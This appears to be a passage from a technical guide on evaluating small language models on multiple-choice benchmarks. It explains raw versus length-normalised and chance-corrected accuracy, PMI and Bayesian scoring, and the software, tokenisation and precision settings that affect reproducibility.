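If the model gives "no" a probability of 30%, "yes" needs only 16.4% to win. If the software counts the leading space, "yes" has 4 characters and "no" has 3, so "yes" needs 20.1%. Either way, "yes" can win even when the model gives "no" a clearly higher probability.

Dividing by characters favours "yes" over "no" because it is longer. This can raise a model's BoolQ score, since "yes" is correct more often. In Gu and colleagues' tests, dividing by characters gave the best BoolQ score for 7 of 15 models, the same number as using no correction. They call this an accidental side effect and use the raw score for BoolQ. They also considered PMI, which would offset a model's general preference for one of the two words, but decided that a model should be able to produce such common words without help.

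### The other meaning of "normalised"

"Normalised" can also mean that someone has rescaled a finished accuracy so that guessing scores 0. For a test with k options per question, the formula is

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Hugging Face adopted this correction for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, multiplying the result by 100 so that a perfect score is 100. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that a raw 50 on a two-option test becomes 0. The correction changes SmolLM2-135M's model-card scores from 42.1% to 22.8 on HellaSwag, from 68.4% to 36.8 on PIQA and from 51.3% to 2.6 on WinoGrande.

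Length normalisation happens before the software picks an answer, so it can change which questions a model gets right. Chance correction happens after the software has marked every question. It can't change the order of the models on a single test whose questions all have the same number of options, but it can change their order on an average over several tests. Ten raw points are worth 20 corrected points on PIQA and 13.3 on HellaSwag, so PIQA gains weight:

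| | PIQA | HellaSwag | Raw average | Chance-corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70% | 40% | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| Model Q | 66% | 45% | 55.5 | 29.3 |

When a benchmark combines parts with different numbers of options, each part needs its own correction before averaging. In *Raw results to normalized results*, Ilyasch2 could not work out the leaderboard's score for MuSR, a reasoning test, from the overall raw score. The leaderboard's staff replied that each part has its own lower bound, which is 0.5 for the murder mysteries because they have two options. The overall raw score doesn't contain enough information to correct each part separately.

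Both kinds of normalisation can apply to the same number. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, schnell18 applied the chance correction to the harness's acc_norm values and matched the leaderboard's MuSR score of 3.76 for Llama-2-7B. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, schnell18 got 18.61 instead of the leaderboard's 9.57 because the code had set the guessing level to 0. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and correcting for a guessing level of 10% gives the leaderboard's score, (18.61 − 10) / 0.9 = 9.57.

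schnell18's code also replaces any score below chance with 0. This looks harmless but slightly favours models that are guessing. If a model scores 23% on one four-option test and 27% on another, its corrected scores are −2.7 and 2.7, which average 0. Replacing the negative score with 0 raises the average to 1.3.

"Raw" is as ambiguous as "normalised". In *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*, the staff told Abulaphia that the first leaderboard's scores were all raw. They meant that the scores weren't corrected for chance, but the ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores were length-normalised. The harness itself doesn't apply the chance correction. In *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?*, the staff told chenxiaobooo that they normalise scores only to display them on the leaderboard.

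### A Bangla model with the wrong formula

*Surpassing Scale by Efficiency* (Nandi, 2026) presents a 135-million-parameter model for Bangla, made by training SmolLM2-135M further with a larger vocabulary. The paper calls its main score acc_norm and defines it with the chance-correction formula. If that definition is right, the published score of 0.237 on the Bangla version of MMLU, which has four options per question, would require an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.237, or 42.8%.

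| Test | Options | Published score | Accuracy needed if the formula is right | Chance-corrected score if the published score is an accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA_bn | 2 | 0.545 | 77.3% | 0.090 |
| OpenBookQA_bn | 4 | 0.320 | 49.0% | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA_bn | 5 | 0.256 | 40.5% | 0.070 |
| Bangla_MMLU | 4 | 0.237 | 42.8% | −0.017 |

These accuracies are too high to believe. SmolLM2-135M scores 68.4% on PIQA in English, so its Bangla descendant would have to score almost nine points higher on a translated version. The same paper gives Llama-3.2-1B 0.530 on PIQA_bn, which would mean an accuracy of 76.5%. Lee and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy, 76.7%, for that model on the English test, although it was not built for Bangla.

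The published figures are much more likely to be ordinary length-normalised accuracies, which lm-evaluation-harness calls acc_norm. If so, the model gets 54.5% on PIQA_bn, where guessing gives 50%, and 23.7% on Bangla_MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

On Bangla_MMLU, the new model scores 0.237 and Gemma 3 270M scores 0.234. Nandi cites this as a case where its model beats one twice its size. If the scores are chance-corrected, both models are well above guessing. If they are uncorrected accuracies, both are slightly below guessing, and a 0.3-point lead is not evidence that the new model is better at the subjects tested.

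## Choosing between raw and normalised accuracy

In Bochkov's tests, SmolLM2-135M scored 64.4% on ARC-Easy by raw accuracy and 58.8% by length-normalised accuracy. On HellaSwag, the normalised score was higher, at 43.0% against 35.4% for raw accuracy. A developer who picks a scoring rule for each test after seeing the results can therefore gain several points per test.

### Two opposite errors

Raw scoring tends to favour short options, and dividing by length can favour long ones. Both biases appear in a simple invented model where two options fit the question equally well and each has a log-probability of a fixed −5 plus −0.25 per character.

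| | Short option, 12 characters | Long option, 40 characters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −5 − 3 = −8 | −5 − 10 = −15 | short |
| Per character | −8 / 12 = −0.67 | −15 / 40 = −0.38 | long |
| Raw, with 0.25 added back per character | −5 | −5 | tie |

Dividing an option's log-probability by its length gives long options a better average, because the penalty for starting the option is spread over more characters. Real options fall somewhere between the case with no starting penalty, where dividing would be exactly right, and the case with no per-character penalty, where the raw score would be.

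The start of an answer is the hardest part to predict because the model has the least context there. Once "wedge" is in place, "it open" is easy to predict. The same thing happens within a single word. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of grammar, examines verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural form takes one. It finds that, after early training, the two-token form always has the higher average log-probability per token, whichever form is correct. The second token is nearly certain once the first is given, which raises the average. With invented numbers, a two-token answer with log-probabilities of −6.0 and −0.2 averages −3.1, so it scores higher than a one-token answer at −4.0 even though the one-token answer is more probable.

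The effect continues in longer texts. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that average log-probability rises steadily throughout a model's response, and *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) puts the rise at about 0.15 per 10 tokens after the twentieth token. Most ARC and PIQA options are too short for this later rise to matter much. The second study also finds unusually high probabilities at the start of responses, because models often open with stock phrases such as "To solve this problem". Benchmark options rarely begin that way, so their first few tokens probably matter more than the slow rise afterwards.

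Switching rules can therefore replace one error with another. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares pairs of sentences, keeps the raw rule, arguing that normalising only moves the bias and makes it depend on the tokeniser. In one of its grammar tests, the grammatical sentence is the longer one, and a model that should fail passes once its scores are normalised by length.

### Length in HellaSwag

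In half of HellaSwag's questions, the endings differ in length by more than 17%. Chizhov and colleagues scored each ending by its average log-probability per token and found that Llama 3.2 1B got 72% right when the correct ending was the longest, but 59% when the longest ending was wrong. This gap is consistent with per-token averaging favouring long endings.

The two groups contain different questions, so this isn't proof. Questions with a long correct ending may be easier, for instance because their machine-written wrong endings are short and poor. Scoring both groups by the raw rule as well would help separate the explanations. If the gap reversed, most of it would come from the choice of scoring rule.

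Given the same figures and the model's overall accuracy of 62%, the correct ending must be the longest in roughly a quarter of the questions, so a program that always chose the longest of the four options would do little better than guessing. The higher normalised scores on HellaSwag therefore probably don't come from correct endings tending to be longer. A likelier reason is that the raw rule's preference for short endings lowers accuracy more there. The penalty for starting an ending is small compared with the total for a 60-character ending, so dividing by length over-corrects only slightly.

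ARC answers are often much shorter, so the starting penalty makes up a larger share of the total. That would explain why normalising lowers SmolLM2-135M's ARC-Easy score, but the simple model is too crude to confirm it.

GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, has its own length bias. Chizhov and colleagues removed every question with a relative length difference above 0.3. Between 0.15 and 0.3, they removed a question only if the longest ending was correct. The longest ending is therefore always wrong in the remaining questions with a difference above 0.15, so a rule or model that prefers long endings loses points for that preference alone.

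### How OLMES chose its rules

The OLMES standard sets one scoring rule for each test. To choose these rules, Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models on ten tests in the cloze format, using four rules: raw, per token, per character and PMI, which compares an option's probability with and without the question. They then counted how many models got their highest accuracy from each rule.

| Test | Models that scored highest under each rule | Rule chosen | Gap to the best rule, in points |
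|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | character 15 | character | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | character 13, raw 1, token 1 | character | 0.1 |
| Social IQA | character 13, token 1, another rule 1 | character | 0.1 |
| PIQA | character 7, token 7, another rule 1 | character | 0.2 |
| MMLU | PMI 8, character 7 | character | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | PMI 15 | PMI | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | PMI 10, character 5 | PMI | 0.2 |
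| CommonsenseQA | PMI 8, character 5, raw 1, token 1 | PMI | 0.6 |
| BoolQ | raw 7, character 7, PMI 1 | raw | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | all rules give the same score | raw | 0.0 |

The last column compares the chosen rule with whichever rule suited each model best. Even on BoolQ the gap is only 1.1 points, so using one rule for all models lowers accuracy very little.

PMI did slightly better than the character rule on MMLU, but it needs an extra run of the model for every option, and Gu and colleagues use it only where they see a strong reason. They preferred normalising by characters rather than tokens partly because lm-evaluation-harness already provides the character rule.

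*Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of fine-tuning very small models, finds that the character rule often gives higher scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. But models trained to output an answer label often scored better with the token rule.

### Why the highest score can be the wrong guide

Choosing the rule that gives the highest accuracy makes sense if an option's length carries no information about whether it is correct. Any preference for short or long options then lowers accuracy on average, so the rule with the weaker preference should usually score higher. This may be nearly true of HellaSwag.

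In some tests, the correct option may tend to be longer than the wrong ones. If it is longer in 70 of 100 two-option questions, a rule that always picks the longer option would score 70% without using the model. A model with real knowledge, scored by a less biased rule, might get 65%. Choosing the scoring rule with the higher accuracy would then select the one that doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

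BoolQ is a real, milder case. In the OLMES experiment, the character rule matched the raw rule on BoolQ partly because it happens to favour "yes", the more common answer.

The more accurate rule can also change with the prompt. Under OLMES, with five worked examples, the character rule was best on ARC-Easy for 13 of 15 models. In Bochkov's results, the raw rule is better on ARC-Easy for all three sizes of SmolLM2, by 2.1 to 5.7 points. Bochkov probably used no worked examples, since the normalised scores for SmolLM2-135M nearly match those Li got without them. Examples show the kind of answer required, which may make the start of an answer more probable and dividing by length more accurate. The disagreement could also come from the different models tested, but a claim about the best rule for ARC-Easy is still hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

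A better criterion would ask what a rule does to comparisons. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, make this objection to OLMES and test an alternative. They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters, which shared an architecture and training set-up but learned from different text in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They judged each way of testing by three properties:

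- whether a model's scores rise as it trains;
- how far the best model's score is above chance, relative to the noise;
- whether the ranking of the models stays the same from one checkpoint to the next.

They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in one choice and counted how often each option did better. The character rule won 55% of its comparisons, a small advantage that came mainly from distance above chance. PMI won 66% of its comparisons on distance above chance, the most of any rule, but only 18% on whether scores rise with training. So PMI can raise small models' scores above chance and still track their improvement poorly. This is a problem for OLMES, which assigns PMI to three tests largely because it raises accuracy.

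The evidence on PMI is limited, though. Only five of the Spanish tests had PMI scores, and none of the French tests did. With three larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, PMI's win rate on distance from chance dropped to 17%. None of these results come from the English tests that small-model tables use.

Qian and colleagues found that which accuracy rule was used mattered much less than whether accuracy was used at all. At 2 billion parameters, measuring the probability of the correct answer, without comparing it with the wrong ones, won 93% of its comparisons, while accuracy won 6%. Developers watching a training run therefore have good reason to record this probability alongside whichever accuracy they report in the final table.

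Their most striking example shows how much a whole set-up can matter, but it is very weak evidence about normalisation. Two reasonable-looking set-ups produced rankings of six Norwegian models with a Kendall correlation of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs changed places. One set-up used no length correction and the other divided by the number of characters, but they also differed in answer format, metric, rescaling and averaging. The second set-up also scored answer letters, which are one character long, so the division had no effect.

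### Bayesian accuracy

If the problem is a known preference for certain answer lengths, another option is to estimate that preference and subtract it. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Koen Oostermeijer, ICML 2026) proposes this approach. It ties the bias of both raw and normalised accuracy to the distribution of answer lengths in the test, which fits the contrast between HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. It also introduces "Bayesian accuracy", which adds an explicit prior over answer length, meaning an assumption about how likely each length is before the model's scores are considered.

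A simple version shows how a prior can cancel a length effect:

1. Start with the model's probability for each option, P(y | x).
2. Multiply it by a weight w(L) that depends only on the option's length L.
3. Divide by the sum of these products over all the options, so that they add up to 1. The result is the option's posterior probability.
4. Choose the option with the highest posterior.

In symbols, for options y₁ to yₖ with lengths L₁ to Lₖ:

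posterior(yᵢ) = P(yᵢ | x) w(Lᵢ) / [P(y₁ | x) w(L₁) + … + P(yₖ | x) w(Lₖ)]

The denominator is the same for every option, so only the numerator affects the ranking. Suppose log-probability falls by b for each extra character. Setting w(L) = exp(bL) turns the logarithm of the numerator into

log P(y | x) + bL.

The second term exactly cancels the penalty for length. In the example with 12 and 40 characters, b is 0.25, so both options score −5 and each has a posterior of 50%. This is the simplest prior that removes a linear effect of length, and Oostermeijer's prior may take a different form.

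Bayesian accuracy uses log-probabilities that the software has already computed, so it needs no extra runs. Oostermeijer reports that it has consistently lower length bias than raw or length-normalised accuracy across several benchmarks and different numbers of worked examples.

The length correction removes only linear effects, and the relationship between length and log-probability is probably curved. If later tokens are easier to predict, the fortieth character lowers the log-probability less than the tenth, and a single value of b will be too small for short options and too large for long ones. The simple version also requires someone to choose b. Estimating it from each model's own scores would give every model a slightly different rule, and whether a model gets a question right could then depend on the other questions in the test.

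Low length bias also doesn't guarantee a good ranking, since a model that picks at random has no length bias. The new rule still needs the kind of test that Qian and colleagues applied to the older ones.

A correction based only on length cannot penalise an answer for being irrelevant. The earlier fruit-salad question had a correct option, " coat the slices with lemon juice" (log-probability −16.5, 33 bytes), and two wrong ones, " use salt" (−9.0, 9 bytes) and " call the number on the back of the card" (−18.0, 40 bytes). " use salt" wins when b is below about 0.29 per byte, and the telephone option wins when b is above that. The lemon juice option does not win at any value of b, although it wins under PMI.

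### Rare wordings and PMI

A good answer can have a low probability because it is long, or because the model gives more probability to another wording of the same idea. Researchers call the second problem surface form competition. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues give the example of "bath" and "bathtub" in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*.

Suppose a question asks where someone washed, and the options include "bath" and "sink" but not "bathtub". The probabilities here are invented:

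| | With the question | Without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub (not an option) | 24% | | |
| bath | 6% | 0.5% | 12 |
| sink | 10% | 2% | 5 |

The model gives the right idea a probability of 30%, but most of that goes to a word that isn't on the list, so scoring by raw probability picks "sink". PMI compares the ratios and picks "bath". This is the usual argument for PMI, and Gu and colleagues rely on it for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Before such explanations became common, the corrections looked like rules of thumb, and *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, 2022) describes both length normalisation and probability calibration as task-specific heuristics.

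If unlisted wordings were the main problem, moving their probability onto the listed options should raise accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with six language models and three datasets. They put the options in the prompt and added as little as one worked example. In most instances, this removed any effect that unlisted wordings could have had on the answer, but accuracy didn't always improve.

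For instance, in the invented example with the options in the prompt, the model might give the wrong answer, "sink", 50% and "bath" 45%. Only 5% is left for every other wording, and adding all of it to "bath" would only produce a tie, so probability lost to other wordings doesn't explain the error.

This weakens the case for treating a PMI gain as recovered knowledge, but it doesn't rule out using PMI in the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the options and much of the probability can still go to other wordings.

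*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) finds that both raw and length-normalised scores depend on superficial features of the options. It proposes a score that measures only how much the question changes each option's probability. This score stays stable when the options are modified, which is desirable, but a stable score can still rank models in the wrong order.

### Whether the order of models changes

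Bochkov's results give both scores for three models from one family. Each cell shows raw accuracy first and normalised accuracy second.

| Test | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM2-360M | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 35.4% / 43.0% | 43.1% / 56.3% | 53.4% / 71.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.4% / 58.8% | 70.2% / 68.2% | 77.9% / 73.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.1% / 29.6% | 36.3% / 38.1% | 44.4% / 47.3% |
| PIQA | 68.4% / 68.4% | 71.4% / 71.8% | 77.0% / 77.2% |

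The choice between raw and normalised accuracy never changes the order of the models, as expected given how much they differ in size, but it does change the gaps between them. On HellaSwag, the 360M model leads the 135M model by 7.7 points on raw accuracy and by 13.3 on normalised accuracy. Anyone who describes one model as "13 points better" therefore has to say which accuracy they used.

Models with closer scores could easily swap ranks. On ARC-Easy, normalising lowers SmolLM2-135M's score by 5.7 points but the 360M model's by only 2.1. A rival with a raw score of 62.0% would be 2.4 points behind SmolLM2-135M, but if normalising lowered its score by only 2.1 points, it would end up 1.2 points ahead.

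A published reversal with larger models and a different pair of rules appears in cloze-format ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected from two papers. The Llama 2 paper divides by the number of characters and puts MPT-7B ahead of Falcon-7B, by 42.6% to 42.4%. The paper on OLMo, Ai2's first open model, uses PMI and puts Falcon-7B ahead, by 47.5% to 46.5%. Neither used worked examples. The first gap is only two or three questions, and the software may also have differed, so the choice of rule plausibly caused the reversal, but this isn't proven.

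The best place to look for reversals among very small models is Veyra's *Micro-Model-Bench* (2026), a collection of lm-evaluation-harness results. By late August 2026 it had 154 model records, 125 of them marked valid. It has separate raw and normalised columns for HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, so readers can sort the models by each column and compare the rankings.

Comparing one model's raw score with another's normalised score is much more misleading than using the wrong measure for both. Li's HellaSwag score for SmolLM2-135M, 43.0%, matches Bochkov's normalised score, so Li's scores appear to be normalised. Li gives SmolLM-135M 42.7%. Comparing that with Bochkov's raw 35.4% for SmolLM2-135M would make the older model look about 7 points better, when the newer model is 0.3 points ahead on normalised accuracy.

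### Recent papers use different rules

It is easy to compare a raw score with a normalised one by mistake, because papers on small models follow different conventions. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) trained models with 28 to 500 million non-embedding parameters and scored HellaSwag, PIQA and both parts of ARC by summed log-probability, which gives raw accuracy. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 8 to 30 million parameters and used normalised accuracy for HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. Both papers ran these tests in lm-evaluation-harness, so naming the software doesn't identify the scoring rule.

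Cheng and colleagues say they normalise accuracy on all their multiple-choice tests, which include BoolQ. If they did, their BoolQ scoring favours "yes". But they may have reported raw accuracy for BoolQ without saying so, since Veyra's collection of results from the same harness lists only raw accuracy for that test.

Other papers choose between raw and normalised accuracy test by test. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) normalises HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and OpenBookQA because their options vary in length, and uses raw accuracy for its other eleven tests. The *Muir* paper normalises HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge but not ARC-Easy or PIQA. SmolLM2-135M's ARC-Easy score would therefore be 58.8% in one paper and 64.4% in the other.

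*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports both scores for ARC-Easy so that readers don't take either as definitive when the options differ in length. Its normalised score divides by the number of tokens rather than characters, so it isn't the harness's acc_norm. A column headed "normalised" therefore needs a note saying what the software divided by.

### A rule for each test

The OLMES list is a sensible default for a table of small models in the cloze format with five worked examples:

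| Test | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy, Social IQA | per character | raw |
| ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA | PMI | per character and raw |
| BoolQ, WinoGrande | raw | none |

The list's main advantage is that someone else set it, so it is hard to accuse the person running the tests of choosing rules to suit a model. The list could be less biased, though, because it is based on 15 models, of which only four have fewer than 2 billion parameters and none has fewer than 1 billion.

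PMI is the weakest part of this approach because Qian and colleagues' results raise doubts about how well it tracks improvement, though its extra runs take little compute for a 135-million-parameter model. If the software doesn't support PMI reliably, it is reasonable to use the character rule on all three tests instead, as long as every model is scored that way.

Someone with a good reason to use another scoring rule should choose it before running the models in the table. They can try the rules on a few other models of similar size, but they shouldn't try them on the models being compared and keep the one that gives the most flattering results, even if they then apply it to every model.

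Reporting both raw and per-character accuracy takes almost no extra computation, because both come from the same log-probabilities. It lets readers compare the table with papers that use either convention, and it exposes leads that depend on how the software treats length. If model A leads by two points under the main rule and trails by two under the other, the table shouldn't mark a winner on that test. Researchers should then check which questions changed between the two rules. If most of them have a long correct option for one model and a short one for the other, the two models differ mainly in how they respond to length.

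## Running every model in the same software and hardware environment

The quickest way to fill a results table is to copy each model's scores from its paper or model card. Llama-3.2-1B shows how badly this can go. Hugging Face tested it alongside SmolLM2-1.7B in lighteval, and Gu and colleagues tested it under OLMES:

| Test | SmolLM2-1.7B, Hugging Face's run | Llama-3.2-1B, Hugging Face's run | Llama-3.2-1B, OLMES |
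|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 68.7% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| PIQA | 77.6% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.6% | 41.2% | 59.6% |
| WinoGrande | 59.4% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 42.2% | 38.4% | 42.0% |

SmolLM2-1.7B beats Llama-3.2-1B in every row if both models' scores come from Hugging Face's run. If Llama's scores come from the OLMES table instead, Llama wins CommonsenseQA by 16 points and WinoGrande by 3. OLMES puts five worked examples in the prompt and uses PMI scoring on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, while Hugging Face used no examples. Gu and colleagues found the same problem with an older model, Falcon-7B, whose published OpenBookQA scores range from 26.0% to 53.0%.

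Copied scores also tend to be higher than rerun scores. In 2024, Stanford's HELM team reran MMLU on many models with a single set-up and compared the results with the developers' own figures. In the HELM plot that Gu and colleagues reprint, models with higher self-reported scores tended to fall further in the rerun. Some such trend would appear even if every developer were honest, because any random error that raises a self-reported score also raises its gap to the rerun. HELM's prompt may also have suited some models badly. The trend therefore doesn't prove that the developers of strong models exaggerate more.

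Developers have a reason to choose flattering settings, because good scores help promote their models. Biderman and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned models to match one leaderboard's exact format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of lm-evaluation-harness. Researchers sometimes have to copy reported scores, as the LLaMA team did for PaLM and Chinchilla because neither model was public. But anyone can download and run a small open model.

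### SmolLM2-135M on its card and in a rerun

The model card and Li's June 2026 rerun give these scores for SmolLM2-135M:

| Test | Hugging Face's card, lighteval | Li's rerun, lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 42.1% | 43.0% | +0.9 |
| PIQA | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 51.3% | 52.5% | +1.2 |
| ARC-Easy | not given | 58.5% | |
| ARC-Challenge | not given | 29.7% | |
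| Average of the two ARC tests | 43.9% | 44.1% | +0.2 |

Neither run used worked examples. Li loaded the model with Hugging Face's transformers library in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Li used every question and length-normalised the scores except on WinoGrande. The card lists lighteval but not its version, the prompts or the scoring rule.

The card's HellaSwag score is almost certainly normalised, because it is within a point of the normalised score from Bochkov's run of the same model and almost seven points above the raw one. The card's ARC average also suggests normalised scoring, since it is closer to Bochkov's normalised average (44.2%) than to the raw one (46.3%). The PIQA scores match exactly, but this doesn't show which rule the card used, because both rules give the same score on that test.

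That leaves about 90 questions on HellaSwag and 15 on WinoGrande unexplained. Hugging Face's *Custom evaluation tasks for lighteval*, a settings file for another of the company's projects, shows settings that could cause such gaps. It includes a run capped at 1,000 questions per test, and its name for the normalised score suggests that it leaves the leading space out of the length. Its HellaSwag prompt ends with a space and each ending starts with one, so the model gets two spaces in a row unless lighteval removes one. The card's scores may not come from this file. If they did, the 1,000-question cap alone could explain the HellaSwag gap, because the standard error of a score near 42% would be about 1.6 points.

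On WinoGrande, scoring the inserted name as well as the ending could easily change 15 answers, especially for a model whose accuracy is this close to chance. The tested file might also differ from the download, since the model card lists it under a slightly different name, "SmolLM2-135M-8k".

So the two sets of scores agree well, but only Li's come with enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

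### Harness, task and dataset versions

A new release of a harness can change a test without changing its name. In lm-evaluation-harness, the switch from scoring MMLU's answer texts to scoring its letters came with version 0.4.0. Biderman and colleagues ran both methods in version 0.4.2, without worked examples:

| Model | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 58.6% |
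| Llama-2-7B | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 25.4% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 19 points with the older method and by 33 with the newer one. Someone who tested Falcon-7B years ago with the older method and adds Mistral-7B today with the newer one would get a gap that matches neither figure, because the two scores would come from different methods.

Each task in the harness has a short settings file with its own version number, so a table should give both the release and the task version. Even these may not be enough in future, because two people could run the same task in the same release with different prompts. The documentation in *LM Evaluation Harness* includes a guide to migrating from version 0.4 and describes prompt formats that users can switch when they start a run, so it is safest to save the full command as well.

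The questions can also change. The harness downloads them from an online dataset, and the ARC-Easy settings printed by Biderman and colleagues give the dataset's name but not its revision. If the dataset's owner corrects some answers, later runs will use a different answer key. Different programs may also use different copies of a test. The lighteval file, for example, loads lighteval's own copy of Social IQA. Recording the dataset's revision will catch a corrected answer, which a quick comparison of the number of questions with the published total, such as 10,042 for HellaSwag, will miss.

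### From the model file to the log-probabilities

The evaluation also needs to specify the model's exact revision, because developers sometimes replace files or store many checkpoints under one name. The harness lets users select a revision, such as the checkpoint from step 100,000 of Pythia-160M's training.

The next choice is the inference backend, the software that loads the model and does its calculations, such as the transformers library or the faster vLLM. EleutherAI warns that vLLM's output sometimes differs from that of transformers, which it treats as the reference, and provides a script for comparing the two. Small differences can come from adding numbers in a different order, but large ones usually mean that a backend handles part of the model's design incorrectly, which is more likely for a new or unusual architecture. EleutherAI also warns of possible errors on Apple's graphics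 chips and suggests checking that the model gives the same output on the main processor.

Some models, such as Gemma, need a special start token at the beginning of every text. If the developer always used this token in training, a prompt without it is unlike anything the model has learned from, and the model's probabilities can be poor on every question. Only some tokenisers add the token automatically, so two programs can give the model different inputs from the same visible prompt. Adding the token by hand produces two if the tokeniser also adds one.

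Tokenisation at the boundary between question and answer can also introduce hidden differences. A program can split the question and answer into tokens separately and join the results, or it can split the combined text. Biderman and colleagues point out that these methods don't always give the same tokens. Suppose a prompt ends with "The answer is (" and the option is "A)". If the tokeniser has a single token for "(A", splitting the combined text produces a token that spans the boundary, so scoring can't start exactly where the answer does. Splitting them separately avoids this but gives the model a pair of tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data. lm-evaluation-harness avoids most such cases by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

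Maximum input length matters mainly for prompts with many examples. OLMES limits every input to 2,048 tokens, and only a few MMLU questions reach that limit. But GPT-2 Small accepts only 1,024 tokens, and a HellaSwag prompt with ten examples could exceed that. Software usually shortens a long prompt by cutting text from the beginning, so GPT-2 would lose some of its examples, while SmolLM2-135M, which accepts 8,192 tokens, would keep all ten. A prompt also reaches the limit sooner if the tokeniser splits its text into more tokens.

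### Precision, batch size and hardware

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. A graphics card splits each list into parts, sums each part and combines the results. How it splits the list can depend on the type of card and on the batch size, which is the number of texts it processes at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the source of variation when a model runs on a single card, because the other texts in the batch can change the order of operations.

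Such tiny changes matter only when two options are almost tied. A shift of 0.03 in one option's log-probability can reverse the answer if the two are at −12.03 and −12.05, but not if they are at −12 and −15.

The number format affects how large the shifts are. Bfloat16 and float16 both use two bytes per number, but bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits to cover a much wider range. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, while float16 numbers are about 0.016 apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied with batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths, running on two cards, the standard deviation was about 0.33 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0.07 in float16.

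Those measurements come from written answers, but they allow a rough estimate for HellaSwag. For a token with a probability of 50%, a change of 0.33 points shifts the log-probability by about 0.007. If the errors are independent, they add up to about 0.03 over a 15-token ending. Only questions whose best two options are about that close could get a different answer. Even if 40 of the 10,042 answers switched between right and wrong, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about six questions, or 0.06 points.

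A simulation also suggests that flips are rare. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared calculations on single inputs with the same calculations in batches of 16. The highest output stayed the same in all 10,000 trials, although a simple formula had predicted changes in 1.36% of them for bfloat16. But each trial was a single matrix multiplication on random numbers, while a real model does hundreds in a row and carries rounding errors from each to the next.

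The most relevant comparison is between Li's and Bochkov's runs of SmolLM2-135M, both from 2026 and scored by log-probability. Their normalised scores match to one decimal place on HellaSwag and PIQA, and differ by one question on ARC-Challenge and by five to seven questions (0.2 to 0.3 points) on ARC-Easy. These differences probably overstate the effect of hardware, since Bochkov mostly used an older version of the harness and other settings may have differed, but more individual answers may have changed than the totals show. Differences in hardware and batch size are unlikely to explain a gap of several points, but they could decide which of two nearly equal models ranks first.

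Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, often eight or four, which changes the model itself and can consistently lower its score. Gu and colleagues advise against loading models in 8-bit form unless the results are identical. To find which compressed model works best on a phone, evaluators should test the compressed files and label them as compressed in the table.

### A procedure for the runs

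Most of these problems are easy to avoid with a fixed routine:

1. Fix the versions of the harness, the backend and its supporting libraries, and record the revision of every model and dataset.
2. Run a handful of questions and read the complete prompts. The harness has a `--limit` option for this.
3. Reproduce one known score before testing anything new.
4. Run every model with the same settings, on the same type of graphics card.
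5. Save the log-probabilities for every question, as well as the totals.
6. Run one model again with a different batch size and count how many answers change.

SmolLM2-135M is a good model for the third step. This command follows the settings that Li describes, except for the batch size, which Li doesn't give:

```
lm_eval --model hf \
  --model_args pretrained=HuggingFaceTB/SmolLM2-135M,dtype=bfloat16 \
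  --tasks hellaswag,piqa,winogrande,arc_easy,arc_challenge \
  --num_fewshot 0 --batch_size 16 \
  --log_samples --output_path results
```

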